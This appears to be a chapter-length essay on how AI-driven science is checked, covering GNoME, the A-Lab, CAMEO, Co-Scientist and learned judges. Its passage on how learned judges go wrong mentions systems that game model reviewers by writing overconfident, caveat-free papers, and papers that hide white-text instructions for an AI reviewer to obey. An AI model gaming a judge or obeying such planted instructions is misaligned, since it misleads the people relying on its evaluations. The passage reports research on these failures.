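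Usefulness was a separate problem. About 11% of the entries contain one of six radioactive elements, including actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. The search scored compounds only on energy, so it did not penalize scarcity or radioactivity. Cheetham and Seshadri argue that a compound becomes a "material" only when it has shown some useful function, so they regard GNoME's output as a list of proposed compounds. They had not found a strikingly novel one, though they expected that some existed, and they considered the underlying approach sound.

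Estimates of how many GNoME crystals would be disordered differ widely. Nature reported in a 2025 feature that a model trained on experimentally measured structures by the chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues predicted disorder in 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) compared a sample of GNoME structures with experimental records and could link only 0.73% to a known disordered compound. That figure is a lower bound, because the records are incomplete and a manual inspection found many more plausible links. Margraf's figure is a prediction by another learned model, so the true share remains uncertain.

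Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author on the GNoME paper who has since left Google DeepMind, told Nature that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered. He said GNoME was mainly meant to point researchers to promising compounds. A company spokesperson responded to the critics by saying that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted crystals, and that GNoME had helped guide the synthesis of several new caesium compounds.

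In the GNoME paper, 736 of the stable predictions, about 0.2%, matched real crystals. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so this isn't a success rate. The matches show that the method can predict real crystals, but not how many of the remaining predictions are wrong. Later, *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified 17 GNoME structures that chemists had recently made. It also trained a model to predict which of the others they could make, which can't be determined from energy alone. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure and still lasts indefinitely, while there may be no practical way to make a compound on the hull.

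In smaller projects that include laboratory tests, the number of compounds falls sharply between screening and the laboratory result. Dairaghi describes a 2024 search led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute, in which screening cost about $2.50 in electricity per compound identified. The team chose six compounds to pursue and reported one new crystal.

Google DeepMind still presents GNoME as a major discovery. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) writes of 2.2 million new materials and the equivalent of 800 years of progress, but notes that the most promising candidates still need laboratory tests. Disorder has also remained a problem since GNoME. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals with properties a user requests, and its developers had one made as a test. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites a later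 analysis arguing that this compound belonged to a known disordered family. The review calls disorder a difficult failure mode for current systems and describes newer ones trained directly on disordered structures from experiments.

### A robot that judged its own products

Robots could in principle make the laboratory test cheap enough to keep up with the predictions. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was an early attempt, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. People gave it a list of compounds that DFT predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each one, the A-Lab worked as follows:

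1. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray measurement.
3. Software identified the compounds in the product and estimated their shares by weight.
4. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

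The evaluator in this loop was the software that interpreted the X-ray measurements. X-rays scatter from a crystal's regularly spaced atoms at particular angles and produce a pattern of peaks. A neural network compared the measured pattern with the patterns of candidate compounds. Another program then carried out *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystals in the sample until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

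The A-Lab had no measured X-ray diffraction patterns for its target materials, so it calculated them from the DFT structures. The laboratory test therefore began with the same assumption as the simulation it was supposed to check, that the atoms were perfectly ordered.

In November 2023, the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Of the 36 products they counted as full successes in the original paper, including two that had needed human help, they found at least one of these problems in 35:

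| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| A very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| A different structure used in the analysis from the one predicted | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that was already known | 3 |

One example is Mg₃NiO₄, which the researchers obtained by regrinding and reheating a sample from the robot. The ordered structure that DFT predicted would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, which the measured pattern lacks. The spacing of the atoms also fits a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample, about a quarter of the way from magnesium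 oxide to nickel oxide.

For some products, even a perfect reading of the X-ray pattern couldn't have settled the question. One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions of the compound have nearly identical patterns. A chemist would need a different kind of test to tell them apart.

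Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, responded to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he supplied more data to support the results and agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In their *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Their manual re-analysis of the X-ray patterns, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, so the official count is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

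The two sides still use different standards. Ceder told Nature that chemists normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success, and the corrected paper explicitly uses that standard. By that standard, the re-analysis supports at least nine in ten of the A-Lab's own verdicts. But it doesn't rebut the charge that the compounds were already known, and the corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or similar compositions for many targets. The X-ray analysis was a fairly good evaluator of whether the robot had made roughly the intended compound, but it couldn't evaluate discovery because it never tested whether a known disordered compound explained the pattern equally well.

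Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relation between a target's predicted stability and whether the A-Lab could make it, though nearly all the targets were on or near the hull. Of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Three others probably failed because of errors in the energies calculated with DFT. When the A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, it kept producing LaMnO₃. DFT places LaMnO₃ 120 meV above the hull, although chemists make it routinely. Because the calculation made LaMnO₃ look much too unstable, it made La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look stable. In the earlier example, an energy for AB that was too high would likewise have made A₃B look more stable than it was.

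Unlike GNoME, the A-Lab was agentic in the sense used here, because it revised its recipes based on what it observed. It recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed, then used calculated energies to predict better routes. One target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, formed poorly because the ingredients first turned into compounds that would release only 8 meV per atom by reacting further. The A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate compound, which would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

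The A-Lab's planning clearly chose actions by their predicted outcomes, and it helped. Still, 30 of the 36 successes came from the initial recipes, which relied on similarity to published ones. Even as an agent, the A-Lab needed a reliable evaluator. Its planning depended on the X-ray analysis as much as everything else did, and a wrong identification could make the robot stop too early or record a reaction that had not happened.

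### CAMEO and independent measurements

*On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* (Kusne, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CAMEO, an earlier closed loop with a narrower task and better checks. The program controlled X-ray measurements at a particle accelerator in California. The researchers wanted a material for optical memory, which stores information by switching the material between a crystalline and a glassy state. The two states should differ as much as possible in how they interact with light.

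The researchers had made 177 samples with different proportions of germanium, antimony and tellurium. After each measurement, CAMEO updated its estimates of which crystal structure forms at which proportions and which proportions would give the largest optical difference. It then chose the next sample, either to reduce its uncertainty or to test near the most promising compositions. It found the best composition, Ge₄Sb₆Te₇, after 19 cycles, which took about ten hours, compared with an estimated 90 hours to measure all the samples.

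The researchers then examined the material with an electron microscope, which revealed a fine mixture of two crystal structures. They also built optical switching devices from it, which performed better than devices made from the standard material, Ge₂Sb₂Te₅. Both tests used different instruments from those that had guided the search, and with the devices the researchers could test the function they cared about. Although an error in the X-ray analysis could have wasted some of CAMEO's measurements, it could not have made a poor device work.

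CAMEO's problem was also easier than the A-Lab's. All the samples had been made before it started, so it didn't have to work out how to make anything, and people had already chosen the three elements and the property to optimise.

### Why a plasma simulator carried over to hardware

Some simulators are accurate enough that a system trained only in simulation works on a real machine. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped device for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot, electrically charged gas, or plasma, away from its walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. During training, the network controlled a simulated plasma and earned more reward the more closely the plasma's shape, position and current matched the researchers'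 targets. The researchers then connected the network to the real tokamak without further training. It held plasmas in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the device at once.

This success is partly due to the fact that a plasma's shape depends mainly on magnetic forces, which physicists can calculate well. Other properties, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, are harder to predict, so the researchers varied them at random within the range seen in earlier experiments. A strategy that worked only for one exact value would have scored badly.

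The researchers also ended a training run with a low reward if the plasma entered conditions that the simulator described poorly or that might damage the machine. The network learned to avoid those conditions, which greatly reduced the risk that it would exploit the simulator's errors there. GNoME had no comparable restriction. Cheetham and Seshadri found that one of its entries, TbSmF₃₀, contains whole molecules of fluorine gas, and they suggest that such entries may arise because gases are difficult to handle in DFT.

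Feedback helped too, because the controller receives new measurements and adjusts the coils 10,000 times a second, so it can correct a small error in the simulator's forecast before the error grows. A prediction of a crystal's stability gets no such corrections, and an error of 20 meV can decide whether the crystal counts as stable. The final test was also quick, since a plasma in this tokamak lasts only a few seconds.

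These conditions are hard to meet. The researchers had to know which parts of the simulator to trust, which quantities to vary, and by how much. They could draw on years of experiments with the same machine. People studying a new class of crystals or an untested drug often lack that knowledge until they have laboratory results.

### The slow check that remains

At the A-Lab's original pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. A hundred such laboratories could do it in three years, if the same methods worked for every crystal. Researchers would then know which crystals they could make, but they would still have to test whether any were useful.

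Some automated laboratories are faster than the A-Lab, which runs 21 experiments a day. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review, describes one that makes thin-film devices such as solar cells from liquid solutions and tests an estimated 216 per working day, about ten times as many. But the A-Lab works with solid powders, which vary in hardness, density and flow and are harder to handle automatically than liquids, and it heats each batch for hours.

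People also still check the results. The A-Lab's developers have published a new X-ray analysis method that refers ambiguous patterns to a human expert, according to Dairaghi. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, researchers built an AI system that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot and checks its own work for mistakes. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the system still needs an expert to supervise it. Such supervision improves reliability but limits speed, because the expert can review only so many results in a day.

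In its July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind calls this a "validation bottleneck" and says the gap is widening in most disciplines. AI systems can now produce ideas, including Co-Scientist's ranked hypotheses, very quickly, but cells still need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish. The company is investing in automated laboratories but warns that they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage. It wants governments to pay for shared facilities and cites a $100 million US National Science Foundation programme. Google DeepMind develops the systems that generate the ideas, so it would benefit from public money for testing them, but researchers in other organisations report a similar imbalance.

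For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

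A backlog can grow even if science hasn't slowed down. A scientist who tests as many hypotheses as before but thinks of twice as many will have a longer list, and may be able to choose better ones from it. How much this helps depends on how well the scientist or a machine can judge, before any test, which hypotheses are worth testing in the laboratory. The quarter whose backlogs shrank may work in fields where AI also speeds up testing, or may use it to discard weak ideas sooner. The survey figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

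## Language models as judges

When no program, database or simulator can score an answer, developers often have another language model do it. This *learned judge* can grade anything that people can write down, from a hypothesis about liver disease to a whole research paper, in seconds or minutes. Its reliability is hard to establish, because researchers mostly use a learned judge when they have nothing better to compare its scores with.

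### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's research assistant Co-Scientist depends on a learned judge to rank its hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), which appeared in Nature in May. A scientist gives it a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a disease, and it then works roughly as follows:

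1. Copies of Google's Gemini model read the literature and propose hypotheses.
2. Other copies criticise the hypotheses and check their claims against papers and databases.
3. A model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one.
4. The results of these matches give each hypothesis a rating.
5. The system improves the hypotheses, adds new ones and holds more matches.

According to Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, the assistant produces its first ideas within 15 minutes and continues ranking and improving ideas for hours or days. This is generate-and-test with a learned judge as the evaluator. The assistant's databases include ChEMBL for drug-like molecules and UniProt for proteins (Google DeepMind, 2026).

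The ratings follow the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the system expects A to win with probability

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, A's new rating is $R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how much a single match counts. Suppose $K$ is 32, A has 1,200 points and B has 1,400. Then $E_A$ is about 0.24. If the judge prefers A, A gains $32 \times 0.76$, or about 24 points, and rises to 1,224, while B falls to 1,376. If the judge prefers B, as expected, A loses only about 8 points and B gains the same number.

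The winner of each match gains as many rating points as the loser loses, so a rating compares a hypothesis only with the others in the pool. Ten worthless hypotheses would produce a ranking that looks just like a ranking of ten good ones. More matches make the ratings a more precise record of the judge's preferences, but they won't correct the ratings if the judge consistently favours a certain kind of mistake.

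Elo ratings can also be calculated from human votes. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a platform that does this, with doctoral students and faculty members voting between the outputs of AI research systems. Human voting is slower and more expensive than using a language model as the judge, but the voters know the field.

### What happened in the laboratory

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and the system chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells. Two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and promoted liver cell regeneration, as Google DeepMind reports in its essay on validation.

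Five drugs are too few for a firm comparison. If two of the five were going to work and the lists were equally good, both would be on Co-Scientist's list by chance three times in ten. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told the reporter that the system's drugs were already well established as antifibrotic and that "there is nothing new here". This is a fair objection to calling the treatments new, but it matters less to whether the system can choose well. Peltz said there was more published evidence for his own two drugs, so Co-Scientist did not simply pick the candidates with the most support in print. Google gave him a small amount of money for the tests.

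The second case concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell containing DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. Some pieces of mobile DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, make their own shells. These pieces of DNA turn up in many species of bacteria, although any one kind of phage can infect only a few. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had found that this happens because the shells pick up tails from different phages. They had not yet published this when they gave Co-Scientist the puzzle. Within two days it returned five explanations, with the right one ranked first.

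Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that Penadés and his colleagues chose the question because they had already answered it in the laboratory. That made the result easy to validate, but it also raised the question of what the system had been able to read. Gottweis and colleagues write that it had "only minimal background information". Kowatek reports that this information included the team's 2023 paper, which described how these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it overlooked the supposed restriction.

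"Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. He was still impressed, because other AI systems failed on the same question, some even when they had the paper containing the answer. Combining scattered findings is valuable, and much human research consists of it. The case is weaker evidence that the system could find an answer if nobody had published the main clue.

Neither case isolates the judge's contribution. If the correct phage explanation was among the five, a random ranking would have put it first one time in five. Measuring the tournament's value would require testing low-ranked hypotheses in the laboratory too, to see whether they fail more often than the top ones. The two cases do show that a learned judge can be useful when a real test follows. The judge has to improve the odds enough for the laboratory to find something among a handful of candidates,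 and the laboratory tests reveal its mistakes. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the developers of Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system, emphasise that a scientist would always be involved.

### Papers graded by a model reviewer

Other systems carry out entire machine learning research projects. The AI Scientist, released in 2024, proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and writes a paper. A model then reviews the paper and gives it a score, which determines whether the result is worth keeping. CycleResearcher goes further by using a reviewing model's scores to train the model that writes the papers.

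*EvoSci* (2026) grades research ideas in two ways. In the first, several model reviewers write conference-style reports, and another model combines them. In the second, ideas compete in pairs. The prompt states that a top AI conference accepted one idea and rejected the other, and the judge has to pick the accepted one. The system had just generated both ideas, so the judge is predicting a decision that no conference has made. Even a perfect prediction would measure only referees' preferences, which are at best a proxy for whether an idea works.

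For a survey published in August 2026, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined how far outsiders can check systems of this kind. They screened 125 works and coded 24 runnable systems in detail, mostly ones that do research on AI itself:

| What the developers disclose | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Prompts | 71% |
| How they selected the results they report | 67% |
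| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| Any method for checking that a result is new | 38% |

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and an execution trace is a log of what the system did. Without either, a reviewer can rerun the code but may not be able to reproduce the reported result.

Nine of the systems had a *closed loop*, in which the results of one step determine the next. Ding and colleagues counted a loop as externally validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker decided whether the system revised its hypothesis. Only CAMEO, the X-ray system from 2020 that chose which alloy to measure next, qualified, and it predates research agents built on language models. In seven others, an internal score, a benchmark or a model reviewer drove the loop. The ninth system's developers claimed a closed loop but released nothing showing how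 the feedback worked.

The count depends on a strict rule. ChatBattery, which proposes battery materials, doesn't qualify because its laboratory test came only at the end. SR-Scientist, which searches for equations that fit scientific data, doesn't qualify because a benchmark score drives it. Yet elsewhere in the survey, Ding and colleagues describe testing an equation against unseen data as a strong check, and such a test could reasonably count as external. The coding is also uncertain, since a second coder, working from the abstracts of ten systems, agreed with the first on only half of the autonomy levels. The two coders agreed on 90% of the released materials, so the finding that developers release code much more often than the records needed to reproduce a run is more reliable.

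### A ladder of checks

Ding and colleagues sort checks into eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it is better evidence that the claim is true, and if it is harder for a system to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that a computer can run | Coding agents |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories |
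| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Proxy score or learned verifier | Most closed loops in the survey |
| VI | Judgement of a human expert | Joint work by people and AI |
| VII | Agreement between agents, or logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | Language models as judges |

A single system can use evaluators from several tiers. Co-Scientist's tournament belongs in tier VIII, its comparison with papers and databases in tier IV, and the tests on liver cells in tier III. Ding and colleagues warn that a system's strongest check can make claims it didn't cover seem more credible. The liver-cell tests, for example, supported two drugs but are not evidence for the other hypotheses the same judge ranked highly.

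Most research agents in the survey rely on the lower tiers. This fits the argument that AI has succeeded most clearly where strong checks exist, though the field is young and the survey focuses on research about AI.

The order of the tiers is debatable, particularly the low position of human experts. Experts are slow and persuasive text can mislead them, but they can notice problems that nobody wrote an automatic test to catch. In the A-Lab case, the robot's X-ray software was a tier III check, but chemists who read the patterns by hand pointed out that known disordered compounds could explain them. A tier therefore describes how hard a check is to game, not how often it is right on a particular question.

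Human review also has weaknesses. In one experiment that Ding and colleagues describe, people supervised a coding agent but saw only its programs' output. The agent never completed a full task, because the reviewers could tell that something was wrong but not where the fault was. The agent's work began to improve again when the reviewers could base their feedback on the code itself.

Learned judges also do much better when they are given the answer. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature, and had AI agents try to discover the laws by experiment. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that models from two companies counted how many laws each agent had found, and that their counts have matched so far. ARIA's staff also checked many of the counts. The judges only had to decide whether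 an agent's description of a law meant the same thing as the actual law, which is closer to comparing a protein prediction with a measured structure than to judging an untested hypothesis.

### How learned judges go wrong

Language models can agree with people fairly well on everyday questions. In an early test that Ding and colleagues cite, GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers about 80% of the time. But agreement with preferences is a weaker standard than correctness. Model judges also have known biases, and may favour the first answer or the longer one.

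*Self-preference* is a more serious bias for automated research. A judge tends to give higher scores to text that it recognises as its own. The scores rise with how predictable the text is to the judge, and a model's own writing is very predictable to it. If the same model writes and reviews a paper, the features that make the paper easy for the model to write also raise its score.

A panel of different models can reduce this bias, but only as far as their errors differ. Suppose each judge's score has an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ judges then has an error variance of

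$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

A panel of ten independent judges ($\rho = 0$) cuts the variance by 90%. With a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 36%, and adding more judges can never raise it above 40%. Debate between models has a similar limitation, because if all of them find the same false claim plausible, discussion can make them more confident without making them right.

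A judge's fixed bias does limited harm if nothing exploits it, but a system trained or selected by the judge's scores learns what the judge rewards. Ding and colleagues cite audits in which model reviewers inflated the scores of papers written by models, rewarded overconfident claims and marked papers down for discussing risks. A system trained on such reviews would learn to write confidently and leave out caveats, whatever its experiments showed. The rising scores from cheap judges in *Rubric Dropout* show that this kind of drift happens in practice. A paper can also hide instructions to the reviewer, for example in white text on a white background, and a model may obey them even if its judgement is otherwise sound.

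These problems matter beyond research agents. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes pilots of AI reviewing tools with the major computer science conferences ICML, STOC and NeurIPS.

Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues, summarised by Ding and colleagues, provide the clearest evidence on judging ideas before anyone has tested them. In the first, experts in natural language processing compared research ideas from their peers with ideas from a language model, without knowing which were which, and rated the model's ideas as more novel. Model judges agreed poorly with the experts. In the follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the model's highly rated ideas did worse than their ratings suggested, so the experts' ratings were also a poor guide to results. Part of the difficulty is that a written proposal may not contain enough information to show whether the idea will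 work.

### Ideas that converge

A judge can only choose among the candidates it receives. If different models propose much the same hypotheses, adding more models will widen the search very little.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind". They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers, about half on materials science and half on biology. Each model responded to each paper ten times, proposing new hypotheses that would extend it. The researchers then converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

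| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answers from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between answers from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of distinct ideas in ten answers from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The effective number would be 1 if all ten answers were identical and 10 if they had nothing in common. Asking ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct idea.

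Bisht and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from training on human preferences, which rewards answers that annotators find familiar. The results are consistent with this, but the models also learned from much of the same published text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Hypotheses that extend the same paper will also resemble each other no matter who writes them. Judging how unusual the convergence is would require the same figures for ten human scientists.

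Convergence is especially hard for a learned judge to detect because judges usually score one idea or compare two. A thousand ideas may each look new compared with the existing literature and still be variations on a few themes. Detecting this requires measuring the collection as a whole, which Ding and colleagues found few idea-generating systems do.

Bisht and colleagues also argue that neither AlphaFold nor GNoME shows that a machine can do research alone, because in both cases people specified the objective, defined the test and interpreted the results. One of their main proposals is to train AI scientists with simulators, which would replace a learned judge with a stronger evaluator wherever a good simulator exists.

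### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics provides the best evidence that a learned judge can support difficult research. Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and a proof checker such as Lean can't verify those proofs until someone translates them into its formal language.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia works on such proofs directly. One part writes a proof, and another, which is a language model, checks it and sends it back for revision if it finds flaws. In February 2026, mathematicians held the first round of the First Proof challenge, using ten research problems they had kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result of any entrant.

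In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026), Nie, Ye and colleagues measured how much such a verifier can help, assuming that experts make the final decision but have time to read only a few proofs. Discarding a rare correct proof is then a worse mistake than sending the experts a wrong one. The researchers therefore limit the share of valid proofs the verifier may reject, to 5% for example, and try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible within that limit.

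Their method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from confirming them:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts, splits those again, and continues until the pieces are small.
2. At every level, from the whole proof down to the smallest piece, a model looks for possible errors.
3. Another model examines each alleged error and decides whether it is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof. It does this several times.
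4. OSVerify rejects the proof if the second model confirms any one error often enough.

The method relies on a specific objection being easier to assess than the correctness of a long proof. It also gives a model a reason to look at every part of the proof. The usual alternative is to have a model judge the whole proof many times and count the votes. More votes helped only up to a point, because the model accepted some wrong proofs nearly every time.

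Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on problems with known solutions, which they hid from the verifier. They used fairly weak models to imitate research problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. On average, OSVerify passed 46% fewer invalid proofs to the experts than voting did, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the model that confirms errors.

The earlier formula for the share of passes that are good also shows how much reading this saves, because the experts read 1 divided by that share for each valid proof they find. The table applies it to the results of one model, gpt-oss-120b, on research-level problems, with each verifier wrongly rejecting 5% of the valid proofs:

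| Filter | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs to read per valid one, if 1% are valid | The same, if 50% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Voting | 36% | 68 | 1.7 |
| OSVerify | 58% | 45 | 1.4 |
| OSVerify with training | 62% | 40 | 1.4 |

Even the best of these filters has a false-positive rate of 38%. A search for one good candidate in a million would need a rate hundreds of thousands of times lower, so this filter could not fill the role in such a search that the exact scoring program filled in FunSearch. It still reduces the experts' reading by more than half when good proofs are rare.

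OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Combined with an AI system that writes proofs, it helped settle three conjectures in the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. Human experts have confirmed the proofs.

### Whether these results had a cheap evaluator

Aletheia's verifier was fast but could make mistakes, while the experts who confirmed the Langlands proofs were far more reliable but much too slow to guide a search through millions of candidates. So none of these results depended on an evaluator like FunSearch's, which was both fast and exact.

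Aletheia poses a problem for the argument's first step, the claim that nearly every celebrated result from a non-agentic system depended on a cheap, reliable evaluator. It solved research problems with a learned judge, and its cycle of writing, checking and revising looks much more like a fixed loop than like an agent choosing its own course. The Langlands proofs don't count against this step, because Nie and colleagues describe the system that wrote them as agentic. Both cases also seem to weaken the second step, since learned judges are helping with work that no program can score.

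Language models are unusually well suited to judging mathematics because everything that makes a proof right or wrong is on the page. One model can point to a specific bad step, and another can check it. A model judging the argument for a fibrosis drug can find contradictions in it, but the drug's effect depends on facts about liver cells that may not be written down anywhere. Better reasoning would help a judge in both fields, but in biology it can't replace measuring those facts.

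The last column of the table suggests another reason why a fallible judge was enough. When half of the proofs are valid, experts need to read only about two to find a good one, even without a filter. An evaluator has little to filter out when the model rarely proposes bad answers, whereas FunSearch needed around a million samples and could not have worked without an evaluator.

Cheap, reliable evaluators may still have played a part earlier, during training. Developers have trained many reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and AlphaFold likewise learned from measured protein structures that it no longer needed once trained. If the model behind Aletheia acquired its mathematical skill from other problems with checkable answers, the evaluators that checked them contributed to its First Proof solutions.

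## Research where nobody can state the check in advance

The mathematicians who read Aletheia's proofs worked slowly, but they agreed on what makes a proof valid. Other researchers sometimes lack that agreement. A problem may have no evaluator because the test takes years or because nobody yet knows what would count as success, and waiting for a result helps only in the first case.

### Slow tests and unsettled standards

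A drug trial is slow, but researchers know in advance which result would show that the drug works. Developers can partly get around such delays by learning from outcomes once they arrive. *Future-as-Label* (2026), from the company Lightning Rod Labs, describes how to train language models to predict events such as elections and court decisions from information available beforehand, rewarding them according to what then happened. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, suggest a surrogate evaluator that learns from past trials to estimate a new candidate's eventual result. Researchers would have to correct it whenever real results came in, because a search would otherwise exploit its mistakes.

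Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging new ideas the *verifier gap*, and they count slow tests as its milder form. The gap is more severe for a new concept, because the problems that would show its worth may not exist yet.

Entropy is one of their examples. Rudolf Clausius coined the name in 1865 for a quantity that changes by the heat flowing into a system divided by the temperature. Engineers of the time could score a steam engine by the work it got from a ton of coal. Naming entropy made no engine better, so by that measure it was worth nothing. Ludwig Boltzmann later connected entropy with the number of ways to arrange a system's atoms, and in 1948 Claude Shannon used a formula of the same form to show how far a message can be compressed. The $kT\ln 2$ that probably makes many of GNoME's crystals disordered is also an entropy term. Nobody in 1865 could have tested the concept on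 information theory or a list of computed crystals, because neither existed.

Cao and Yang give a condition for when a concept pays for itself. Let $L(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to problem $f$ that a search can find within its budget, $L'(f)$ the same length once the concept $\pi$ is available, and $L(\pi)$ the length of the concept's definition. For a family of problems $F$, the concept must satisfy

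$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f),$$

and it must also bring some problems within reach that the search could not solve before. Suppose the definition takes 50 words and saves 10 words in every solution. If researchers know of three problems where it helps, the concept costs 20 words more than it saves. If there are 100 such problems, it saves 950. The arithmetic is trivial, but an evaluator has to know what belongs in $F$, and for a new concept nobody does.

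The argument depends on the assumptions that much of a concept's value comes from its use on later problems, and that nothing measurable at the start predicts that value well. Entropy only partly supports the second assumption. Clausius used it to state a law of nature in one line, that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, so a measure that rewards short explanations of known facts would have given it some credit. Cao and Yang accept such measures as provisional guides and claim only that they miss part of a concept's value. Their examples are also all successes. Measuring how badly early measures perform would require including concepts that looked just as promising but turned out to be of little use.

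The argument would be weaker if a judge could pick out the concepts that later proved fruitful using only what people knew at the time. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tried a weak version of this test by training a model on citation data to judge which research ideas would have more impact. The model also worked on papers from later years and on fields outside its training data, and it still worked when the papers being compared had similar authors, institutions, dates and topics. Some future success is therefore predictable. But citations are a proxy for worth, and most cited papers use existing concepts, so the result is little evidence that a model could identify the rare papers that reorganise a field.

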